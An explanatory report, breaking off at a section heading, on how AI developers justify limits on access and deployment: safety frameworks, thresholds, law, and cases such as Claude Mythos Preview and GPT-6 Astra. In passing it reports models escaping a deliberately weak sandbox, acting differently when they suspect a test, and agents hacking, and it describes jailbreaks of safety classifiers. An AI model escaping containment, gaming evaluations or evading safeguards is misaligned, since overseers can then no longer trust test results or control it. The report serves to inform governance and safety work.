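# Setting and justifying limits on what AI systems are built and where they are deployed

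## Kinds of limit, and what a developer must show to justify one

AI developers sometimes limit a system by postponing its training, selling it only to customers they have vetted, forbidding some uses, or requiring a person to approve its actions before they take effect. The best-known cases involve frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A model that helps a security engineer find a flaw in a hospital's network can help a criminal find the same flaw, and the developer often can't tell from the request which of them sent it. With narrower systems, such as a driverless taxi or a program that renews prescriptions, the concern is mostly ordinary error, and the question is when a human can stop supervising.

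While a developer withholds a model, defenders cannot use it to repair their own software, and the developer earns nothing from selling it. The developer therefore needs reasons both to impose a limit and to lift one.

The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs of English, in stages, citing fears of machine-written disinformation, spam and impersonation. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought the fear was overblown, and OpenAI had not published in advance which findings would stop the next stage. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed rules of that sort in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according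 to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies, called safety frameworks, are published documents in which a developer ties levels of dangerous capability to required protections. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks.

### Four things a developer can limit

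- What it trains. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, delayed a training run.
- Who gets access. Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.
- The deployment context, meaning the setting, the task and the users. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons.
- How far the system acts unsupervised. A robotaxi company keeps a safety driver in the front seat.

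Access to a model comes in degrees. The narrowest is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside its own company, before any release or without one. Under restricted access, only vetted users can use the model or certain of its abilities. General release opens it to any customer who accepts the terms. The broadest access comes from publishing open weights, the model's trained parameters, which anyone can then download, run and alter. A developer can close a customer's account as soon as it notices abuse, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied.

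Internal deployment is the safe end of this range for misuse by strangers. But an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) may hold credentials to its developer's own systems, and it can damage those systems or use them to reach systems outside the company, even if no customer ever uses it.

A deployment is supervised if a person must approve the system's actions before they take effect, or can observe the system and stop it in time. Otherwise it is unsupervised. For example, an engineer who reads an agent's log the next morning has not supervised a deletion the agent made overnight.

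A developer can often loosen one limit by tightening another. If it doubts a coding agent's judgment, it might release the agent widely but require approval for every deletion, or let the agent delete freely but only on machines that hold nothing of value. The choice depends on exactly what could go wrong, and the usual decision process begins by identifying that.

### From threat scenario to sign-off

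A developer worried about biological weapons starts with a threat scenario, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make and release a known pathogen. Analysts then work out what that person lacks today and which of those gaps a model could fill. This is called threat modelling. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, describes good threat modelling as a combination of two approaches. Analysts work back from a catastrophe to what a model would have to contribute, and they also start from a model's abilities and project how people might abuse them. They draw on forecasts, expert surveys, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies.

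The developer uses the scenario to derive a capability threshold, which describes a level of dangerous ability at which its framework requires new protections or a halt. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as METR quotes it, if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. "Novice" means anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field.

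The developer then evaluates the model against the threshold. METR reports that Anthropic used several methods for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. It ran uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices, tested how well the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a published set of biology questions. Each method misses something. A question set is cheap and repeatable, but a high score does not mean that a novice could finish the laboratory work. An uplift trial is closer to the scenario but costs far more. Testers also have to bring out the model's full ability, because careless prompting can make a dangerous model look harmless. Seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include a commitment to do this.

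If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards to lower the risk, such as training the model to refuse, filters that catch dangerous requests, monitoring, and limits on access. Securing the weights is also a safeguard, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the filters.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and someone has to judge whether it is acceptable. The Forum lists three inputs to that judgment: how capable the model is, how well the safeguards should work, and how well society could withstand an attack. The last is easy to overlook, but the same model is less dangerous in a world that can produce vaccines quickly, and a developer can do little about that.

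Then a named person or committee signs off or refuses to. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group also approves the threat models at the start. Whoever signs generally works for the company that profits from the release, so much of the dispute over these decisions concerns outside evaluators and published evidence.

In practice, these steps do not always happen in order. If testers break a filter, the developer goes back to build a better one, and a new finding about the threat can change the threshold itself. The process can also begin before a release, since OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, the one above "High", requires safeguards while a model is still in development.

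### Thresholds for danger and thresholds for release

Reports that a model has "crossed a threshold" often don't specify which of two tests is involved. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes an enabling capability threshold from an acceptable deployment threshold. A model crosses the capability threshold if it could contribute to extreme harm when released with no further protection. It meets the deployment threshold if it is safe enough to release with its safeguards on, in the setting planned for it. (The Forum applies the same test to further training.) A model can cross the capability threshold and still pass the deployment test. After a model crosses the capability threshold, the developer has more work to do, and halts only if that work fails.

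METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Those counts date from December 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

Developers describe dangerous abilities much more concretely than they describe acceptable outcomes. Their descriptions of abilities refer to novices and known pathogens, and an expert could at least try to test them. The Forum also collects the wording its members use for deployment decisions. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms. The decision depends on how one interprets those adverbs, so two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about whether the model passes. Meta's version is more specific in one respect, since it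 rates the risk for the planned release, whether closed, limited or with open weights.

Thresholds almost never include a figure for likelihood, such as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a thousand deaths. Nuclear engineers can use figures like this because they have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, and can combine those rates into an estimate for a plant. No such record exists for novices trying to make a pathogen with a chatbot's help. The Forum says that developers' risk estimates are mostly qualitative, and that where numbers appear, they often come from consulting experts, with no historical data behind them. In practice, developers set thresholds through threat modelling and expert judgment. They do have figures for severity. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites as a model, counts an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths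 or tens of billions of pounds in damage.

Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that they stay flexible while the science is young. That is a fair reason, but flexibility also makes it harder for an outsider to show that a company broke its own rule. According to METR, the developers xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores. A score is easy to check, but it measures performance on a test, so someone still has to judge how dangerous a model with a given score is.

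### Three forms of justification

The simplest way for a developer to defend a decision is to show that it complied with a threshold rule, meaning that the model either tested below the capability threshold or tested above it and has the required safeguards in place. Outsiders can check this if the developer publishes its results. But the developer also sets the threshold, and complying with a badly set one is little evidence of safety.

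A second defence is that a release adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. If a search engine gives the same instructions, withholding the model protects nobody. The argument is sound within limits, and most of the frameworks that the Forum surveyed use some form of it, but choosing the baseline is difficult. A developer can fix it at a date, as OpenAI's biology threshold does with the tools of 2021, or let it change with the tools on the market.

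A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose, for illustration, that each new model raises the risk of an attack by 5% over the previous level, and every developer regards 5% as negligible. After ten releases the risk is 1.05^10, or about 1.63, times its original level, even though every release passed the test. A fixed baseline catches this increase, but it may also make a careful company hold back a model while a careless competitor sells the equivalent. This puts the careful company at a disadvantage and gives the public little protection. OpenAI's framework is meant as a compromise. The company may relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model without comparable protection, but only if it confirms that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and still protects more than the competitor does.

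Unlike the first two defences, the third requires someone to show that the system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where British operators must make the argument before they may run a plant. The main claim might be that a coding agent will not destroy customer data while it works in a particular company's test environment. It rests on smaller claims that would together make it true: the agent holds no password to the live database, the test environment has no network route to it, and backups exist that the agent can't reach. Each of these is supported by evidence, such as an access audit or a restored backup. A critic can then attack a particular claim, and if the audit turns out to be six months old, everyone can see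 which part of the argument is no longer supported.

A safety case depends heavily on its statement of use and setting. If the same agent gets a live password, the case no longer holds, even though the model has not changed. This also makes a safety case hard to write for a general release, because the developer would have to argue about every customer and every task at once.

A safety case can be badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the safety case full of errors and blamed a general assumption among the people preparing it that the Nimrod was safe anyway. An AI developer that writes its own safety case a week before launch faces the same temptation to assume its system is safe.

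### What a clean test record proves

Much of the evidence in any of these arguments consists of repeated trials without a failure, and there is an exact limit to what such trials can show.

Let p be the true chance that the system fails on any one trial. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and if the trials are independent it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only one time in twenty:

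(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

With 300 trials and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1% (the exact equation gives 0.99%). If the true rate were above 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. One failure would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

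A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for a system that drafts emails. At a million requests a day, though, that rate means 10,000 failures a day, and 300 trials without a failure cannot rule out a rate just under 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Testing alone is therefore rarely enough for harms that must almost never happen, and the developer has to argue from how the system works or from what surrounds it.

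The bound also rests on two assumptions that often fail in AI tests. The first is that the trials are independent, but 300 rewordings of one request are closer to one trial than to 300. The second is that the trials resemble real use. Attackers search for a request that works, then repeat and share it, so a failure rate measured on ordinary requests is a poor guide to how often they will succeed. Some models also behave differently when the input looks like a test. The bound therefore suits accidents better than misuse. Even for accidents, it applies only to the version tested, and after a substantial software update the earlier results are weaker evidence.

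### What the law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Its heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and took in over $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), from the public AI legislation archive AGORA, such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. The statute does not count internal use as deployment, but the company must still send the state summaries of the risks from internal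 use, by default every three months. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fines reach $1 million per violation.

SB 53 gives the state no power to block a release. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, and analysts for the California State Assembly described this one as "very light-touch". Each company writes its own thresholds, and the state can fine it for breaking them. The company can also change them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law also defines incidents narrowly. Three of the four categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. This helps explain why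 the law did not reach a hack by OpenAI's agents that summer, as *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) found. California has since added a framework for independent audits and a state registry of auditors, as CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Most of its duties match California's, but it is somewhat stricter. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises fines to $3 million after a first violation. It also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement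 with a new state office before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York.

The European Union comes closest to regulating the decision itself. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Enforcement runs from 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 August 2027 for older models. A code of practice explains how to meet those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the code is voluntary; the Act binds a company whether or not it signs the code. The code's safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risks". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes these as models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Companies that sign still draft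 their own criteria, but they must do so before they know which decision they want to reach. They must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must then base their decisions to develop, release and use a model on whether the risk is acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reported that in early December 2026 American states had AI laws but there was no comprehensive federal one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed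 in November that stricter state laws should remain in force.

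## Claude Mythos Preview: a model offered only to selected organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had built, and said it had no plans for a general release. It offered the model to organisations that build or maintain important software, on terms that allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic was worried about its skill at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a flaw to crash a system or take it over.

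Anthropic named the access programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. In early June it expanded the programme from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, in more than fifteen countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

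### What the model could do

By April, Anthropic's older hacking tests had become too easy to be informative. The model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report of test results, records a perfect score on 35 puzzle-style challenges from the public benchmark Cybench, with ten attempts at each. In CyberGym, a harder benchmark, a model must reproduce a known weakness in a real open-source project from a rough description. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 over 1,507 tasks with one attempt at each, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best.

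A test on the Firefox browser came closer to a real attack. Opus 4.6 had found a set of crashes in version 147, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had fixed the underlying flaws in version 148. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview the crashes, sorted into 50 categories, and let it try five times per category to turn one into an exploit that runs code of the attacker's choosing. Opus 4.6 had managed this twice in several hundred attempts. The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes Anthropic's count of 181 working exploits for Mythos Preview. Almost all of them relied on the same two flaws, although the model still beat its predecessors when Anthropic removed those flaws. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer.

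Outside testers tried an early version of the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with common security weaknesses. It completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours and that no frontier model had completed before. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, though the ranges had no active defenders. The model failed on a range that simulates industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

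The results on real software are harder to dismiss. Anthropic reported thousands of serious zero-days (flaws that a program's developers don't know about), including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times. Outsiders can check a few of the flaws, but not yet most of them, because Anthropic is withholding the details until the maintainers have fixed them. Willison found the OpenBSD fix, dated 25 March, and confirmed that the code around it was about 27 years old.

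### A choice the scaling policy did not require

Anthropic held the model back on its own judgment. It states in a footnote to the system card that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction. The card assesses four risks under the policy: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, models that act against their developers' intentions, and models that greatly speed up AI research. Cyberattacks are not among them. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk remained low, and that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low even after a general release.

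Anthropic published no threshold for ending the restriction. It said it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that detect and block their most dangerous outputs, but in its announcement it gave no figure for how reliable the safeguards had to be.

The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it released a significantly more capable model. An online critique, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that the company did not do so in time. The dispute is about when the release happened. Anthropic published the discussion with its announcement on 7 April, but by its own account many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If the critique is right, Anthropic limited access more than its policy required but disclosed the risks later than the policy allowed.

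Anthropic also briefly limited internal deployment. Before it gave staff access to an early version on 24 February, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, the first time it had held such a review.

### The argument for a head start

Anthropic's case for Glasswing has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The ability that helps defenders find and fix flaws also helps attackers exploit them.
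2. Defenders need time to fix what the model finds.
3. Other developers will soon have comparable models, and some of them may not take care over who uses them.
4. So giving defenders the model first lowers the total harm.

The claim that the ability is dual-use is easy to accept, and Anthropic's monitoring reflects it. Anthropic sorts risky requests into those that almost never have an innocent purpose (writing a computer worm), those that sometimes do (developing an exploit) and those that usually do (looking for vulnerabilities). Blocking these requests would take away tools that Glasswing partners need, so Anthropic monitors all three kinds among partners without blocking any, and relies on vetting as the main safeguard.

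But attackers and defenders don't necessarily benefit equally. A defender has to fix every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one that still works. Defenders are helped by the fact that a program has a limited number of flaws, and a fixed one stays fixed. Mozilla's experience suggests both effects are real. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported in November that, according to Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, each round of work with successive Claude models had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". Yet the newest model roughly doubled the previous one's discovery figures. Defenders may therefore need another head start each time a much better model appears.

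People's time limits how quickly flaws get fixed. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Willison quotes him saying that he was spending hours a day on AI-assisted security reports, many of them really good. Someone has to confirm each report, write a fix and test it, and then millions of users have to install it. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so users are in more danger until they update.

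Within weeks, there was evidence that comparable models would spread. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its full attack simulations. AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic still seems to have been ahead at writing exploits. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* cites Anthropic's own figures from a June test on flaws in Chrome, in which Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 10.75 points and GPT-5.5 scored 4.44.

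The head start ends for good when someone publishes an equally capable open model, because nobody can recall open weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates how far away that is by comparing two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and was also tested on longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it on the short tasks, and one released almost seven months before it on the 32-step attack. AISI gives the lag as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Open models also cost less to run. One long attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

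If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns against this extrapolation because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps it had seen, and the estimate cannot show how soon open models will repeat them. Later evidence points to a longer gap, at least for difficult exploits. The Chinese model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), The Decoder reported. Kimi K3 also helped to develop exploits without refusing.

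The head start is therefore probably a few months, perhaps somewhat more for the hardest attacks, but Anthropic wrote that defending the world's infrastructure "might take years". A few months is enough to fix many of the worst flaws in Linux, Firefox or Windows, where each fix protects a very large number of people, but not to repair the old software in every hospital and water company. The argument supports a temporary restriction to protect the most widely used software, and it gets weaker the longer the restriction lasts.

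### One model under two names

On 9 June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, went to the Glasswing partners.

Fable differs from Mythos 5 mostly in its classifiers, separate AI systems that check the exchange for signs of misuse. If they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable, and the user is told. They also check for distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the switch to Opus 4.8. Fable should therefore be little better than Opus 4.8 for a person planning an attack, but it is effectively Mythos 5 for most other people.

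Before a general release, Anthropic had to improve these classifiers and show that they would withstand jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in a public bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, but AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. The bounty result is weak evidence, because a criminal group may try for much longer and needs to succeed only once. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they used one at scale. For the same reason, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, which some business customers disliked.

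Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that in under three months Anthropic went from treating existing safeguards as insufficient to selling a public version. The short interval is a reason to look closely at the tests, but the two decisions are consistent. In June Anthropic used filters to restrict the underlying abilities, and never said those abilities had turned out to be harmless. It set the filters so broadly that most biology questions went to the older model.

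Anthropic kept the arrangement for later versions. On 1 September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Version 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security reported that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, the earlier ones had been stopping a lot of harmless work, which is a drawback of releasing a model early with crude filters.

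The model's own behaviour seems to have improved too. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weak sandbox and gave them tasks, most of which required escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the output of the 5.2 models than in that of other recent Claude models, so the 3.1% figure may overstate how well the 5.2 models behave in ordinary use.

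Access to Mythos has widened as well. In October Anthropic opened three tiers of cyber access to applicants and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a separate programme for life scientists. Enterprise customers outside these programmes can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. This lets them use the model for defence without having open-ended access to it.

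### The government steps in

Until June, Anthropic decided for itself who could use its models. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government vetting of advanced models for up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the Commerce Department's order as the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

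According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter contained no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. As far as it could tell, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic offered a marginal-risk defence, saying that the demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release anything.

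The first point got some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, had reviewed an analysis of the Fable research by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Stamos found no risk that other public models didn't already pose. The second point is also strong, since Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible. Still, the government never published its evidence, so outsiders have mostly heard one side.

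On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fortune (2026) noted that the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and address them.

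OpenAI went through a milder version of this. Also on 26 June, it announced GPT-5.6 Sol and, at the government's request, limited it to about 20 customers. Officials approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI said that Sol did not cross its own risk threshold. It accepted the limit as the quickest way to a broad release, but objected to making such a process "the long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from users and developers. It asked for a "repeatable process" instead, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI released Sol more widely in July, after CAISI had evaluated it. Quartz (2026) observed that a government-curated customer list went beyond the voluntary review in the June order.

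Neither company opposed government involvement in principle. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Representative Lori Trahan complained that much the same things were missing: "No law. No process. No oversight." A government review could be better than a company's own judgment, because officials don't profit from the release and may have secret intelligence about threats. But if officials don't explain which finding led to an order, the company can't tell what it has to fix, and competitors can't tell whether the same rule will apply to their next models.

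### Gemini 4 Argon: two weeks of restricted access

Google also restricted access at first when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. The first users were cybersecurity partners in its Fairwind programme, which vets organisations, admits only approved teams and forbids them to share or resell their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. By mid-October, about two weeks later, developers and businesses could buy access worldwide. Subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans could use Argon in the Gemini app, but people on the free plan could not, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

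Two weeks is too short for defenders to repair much, and Google was still testing Argon during that time, so the limited launch looks more like a final trial than a head start for defenders. Google's longer-lasting restriction resembles the split between Fable and Mythos. Vetted defenders get a version with specialised cyber abilities, and Google planned to admit hundreds more organisations to Fairwind, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*. OpenAI likewise reserves the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra for a small group. By the autumn of 2026, three competing developers were selling a general version of their best model while keeping its strongest hacking abilities for customers they had vetted.

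### Objections to choosing who gets access

Some critics see the restriction as marketing, because a model too dangerous to sell sounds impressive and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*, a trade publication's analysis, called Glasswing the company's "most concrete enterprise moat, and its IPO story". Willison grants that such claims build buzz, but he thinks the caution was warranted, citing people with nothing to gain from it. One of them, the senior Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, said that AI-written bug reports had been mostly junk until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became good. AISI's tests are further independent evidence of the danger. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, compares the case with GPT-2, which OpenAI held back out of general caution, whereas Anthropic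 could name the flaws with Mythos Preview. The danger was therefore real, even if Anthropic welcomed the publicity. A commercial motive still matters to how long the restriction lasts, because a company that gains from exclusivity has a reason to keep it.

The publicity also hurt Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for alarming Washington. Sacks said Amodei had told officials in April that he had built a cyber weapon. Two months later the government took Anthropic's products offline.

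Unequal access is a more serious problem. Chris Boehm, an executive at the security company Zero Networks, told Help Net Security that giving a capability to only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". The launch partners were all American and among the richest technology companies. Anthropic's best reply is that the partners maintain software that everyone uses, so a hospital benefits from a fix to Windows or Linux without using the model itself. That is true of shared software, but not of the hospital's own booking system, which only the hospital or its supplier will examine.

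Money for the people who fix flaws was also scarce. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source groups, compared with up to $100 million in credits for running the model. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* presents the donations as help for open-source maintainers who face a wave of newly found flaws. If the shortage is of people who can check and fix flaws, as Stenberg's account suggests, this split favours finding flaws over fixing them.

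Another concern is that a private company decides who counts as trustworthy. Anthropic can favour its customers or exclude a rival's, and an organisation it turns down has no court to appeal to. The company already has some power over competitors. According to iTnews, Fable 5 launched with a measure that, without telling users, made it less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a competing frontier model. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. Opening applications in October was a smaller improvement, since organisations no longer have to wait for an invitation. The events of June show that handing the choice to officials doesn't solve the problem unless they too have to follow published criteria.

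Finally, vetting organisations does little good if outsiders get in anyway. Crypto Valley Journal's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded Mythos-class model* mentions unauthorised access to Mythos systems through a third party's environment, but gives no details, so the extent of the harm is unclear. The risk grows with the number of partners. If, for illustration, each organisation independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an intruder in, the annual chance of at least one intrusion would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, with 50 organisations and 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, with 200. Widening access to make it fairer therefore makes an intrusion more likely. Anthropic would still host and monitor the model, however, and could shut down a partner's account if an intruder used it.

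## GPT-6 Astra: releasing a model above the highest risk threshold

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although its policy did not require it to, whereas OpenAI was following a written rule with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework and one that none of its earlier models had reached. It began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI may release a model rated Critical only after reducing the risk far enough, and the dispute is over whether it has shown that it did.

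### What a Critical rating requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of ability has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

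- With tools but no human help, it can find and write "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- Given only a general goal, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

OpenAI fears that such a model would let a single attacker cause a catastrophe, for instance by breaking into military or industrial systems.

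The framework requires adequate safeguards before a High model is released, and also during development for a Critical model, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. For Critical models, it also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had not specified any. It wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

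To be released, a model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's top leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Staff are supposed to choose a measure and a minimum result for each safeguard.

### Four weeks from warning to release

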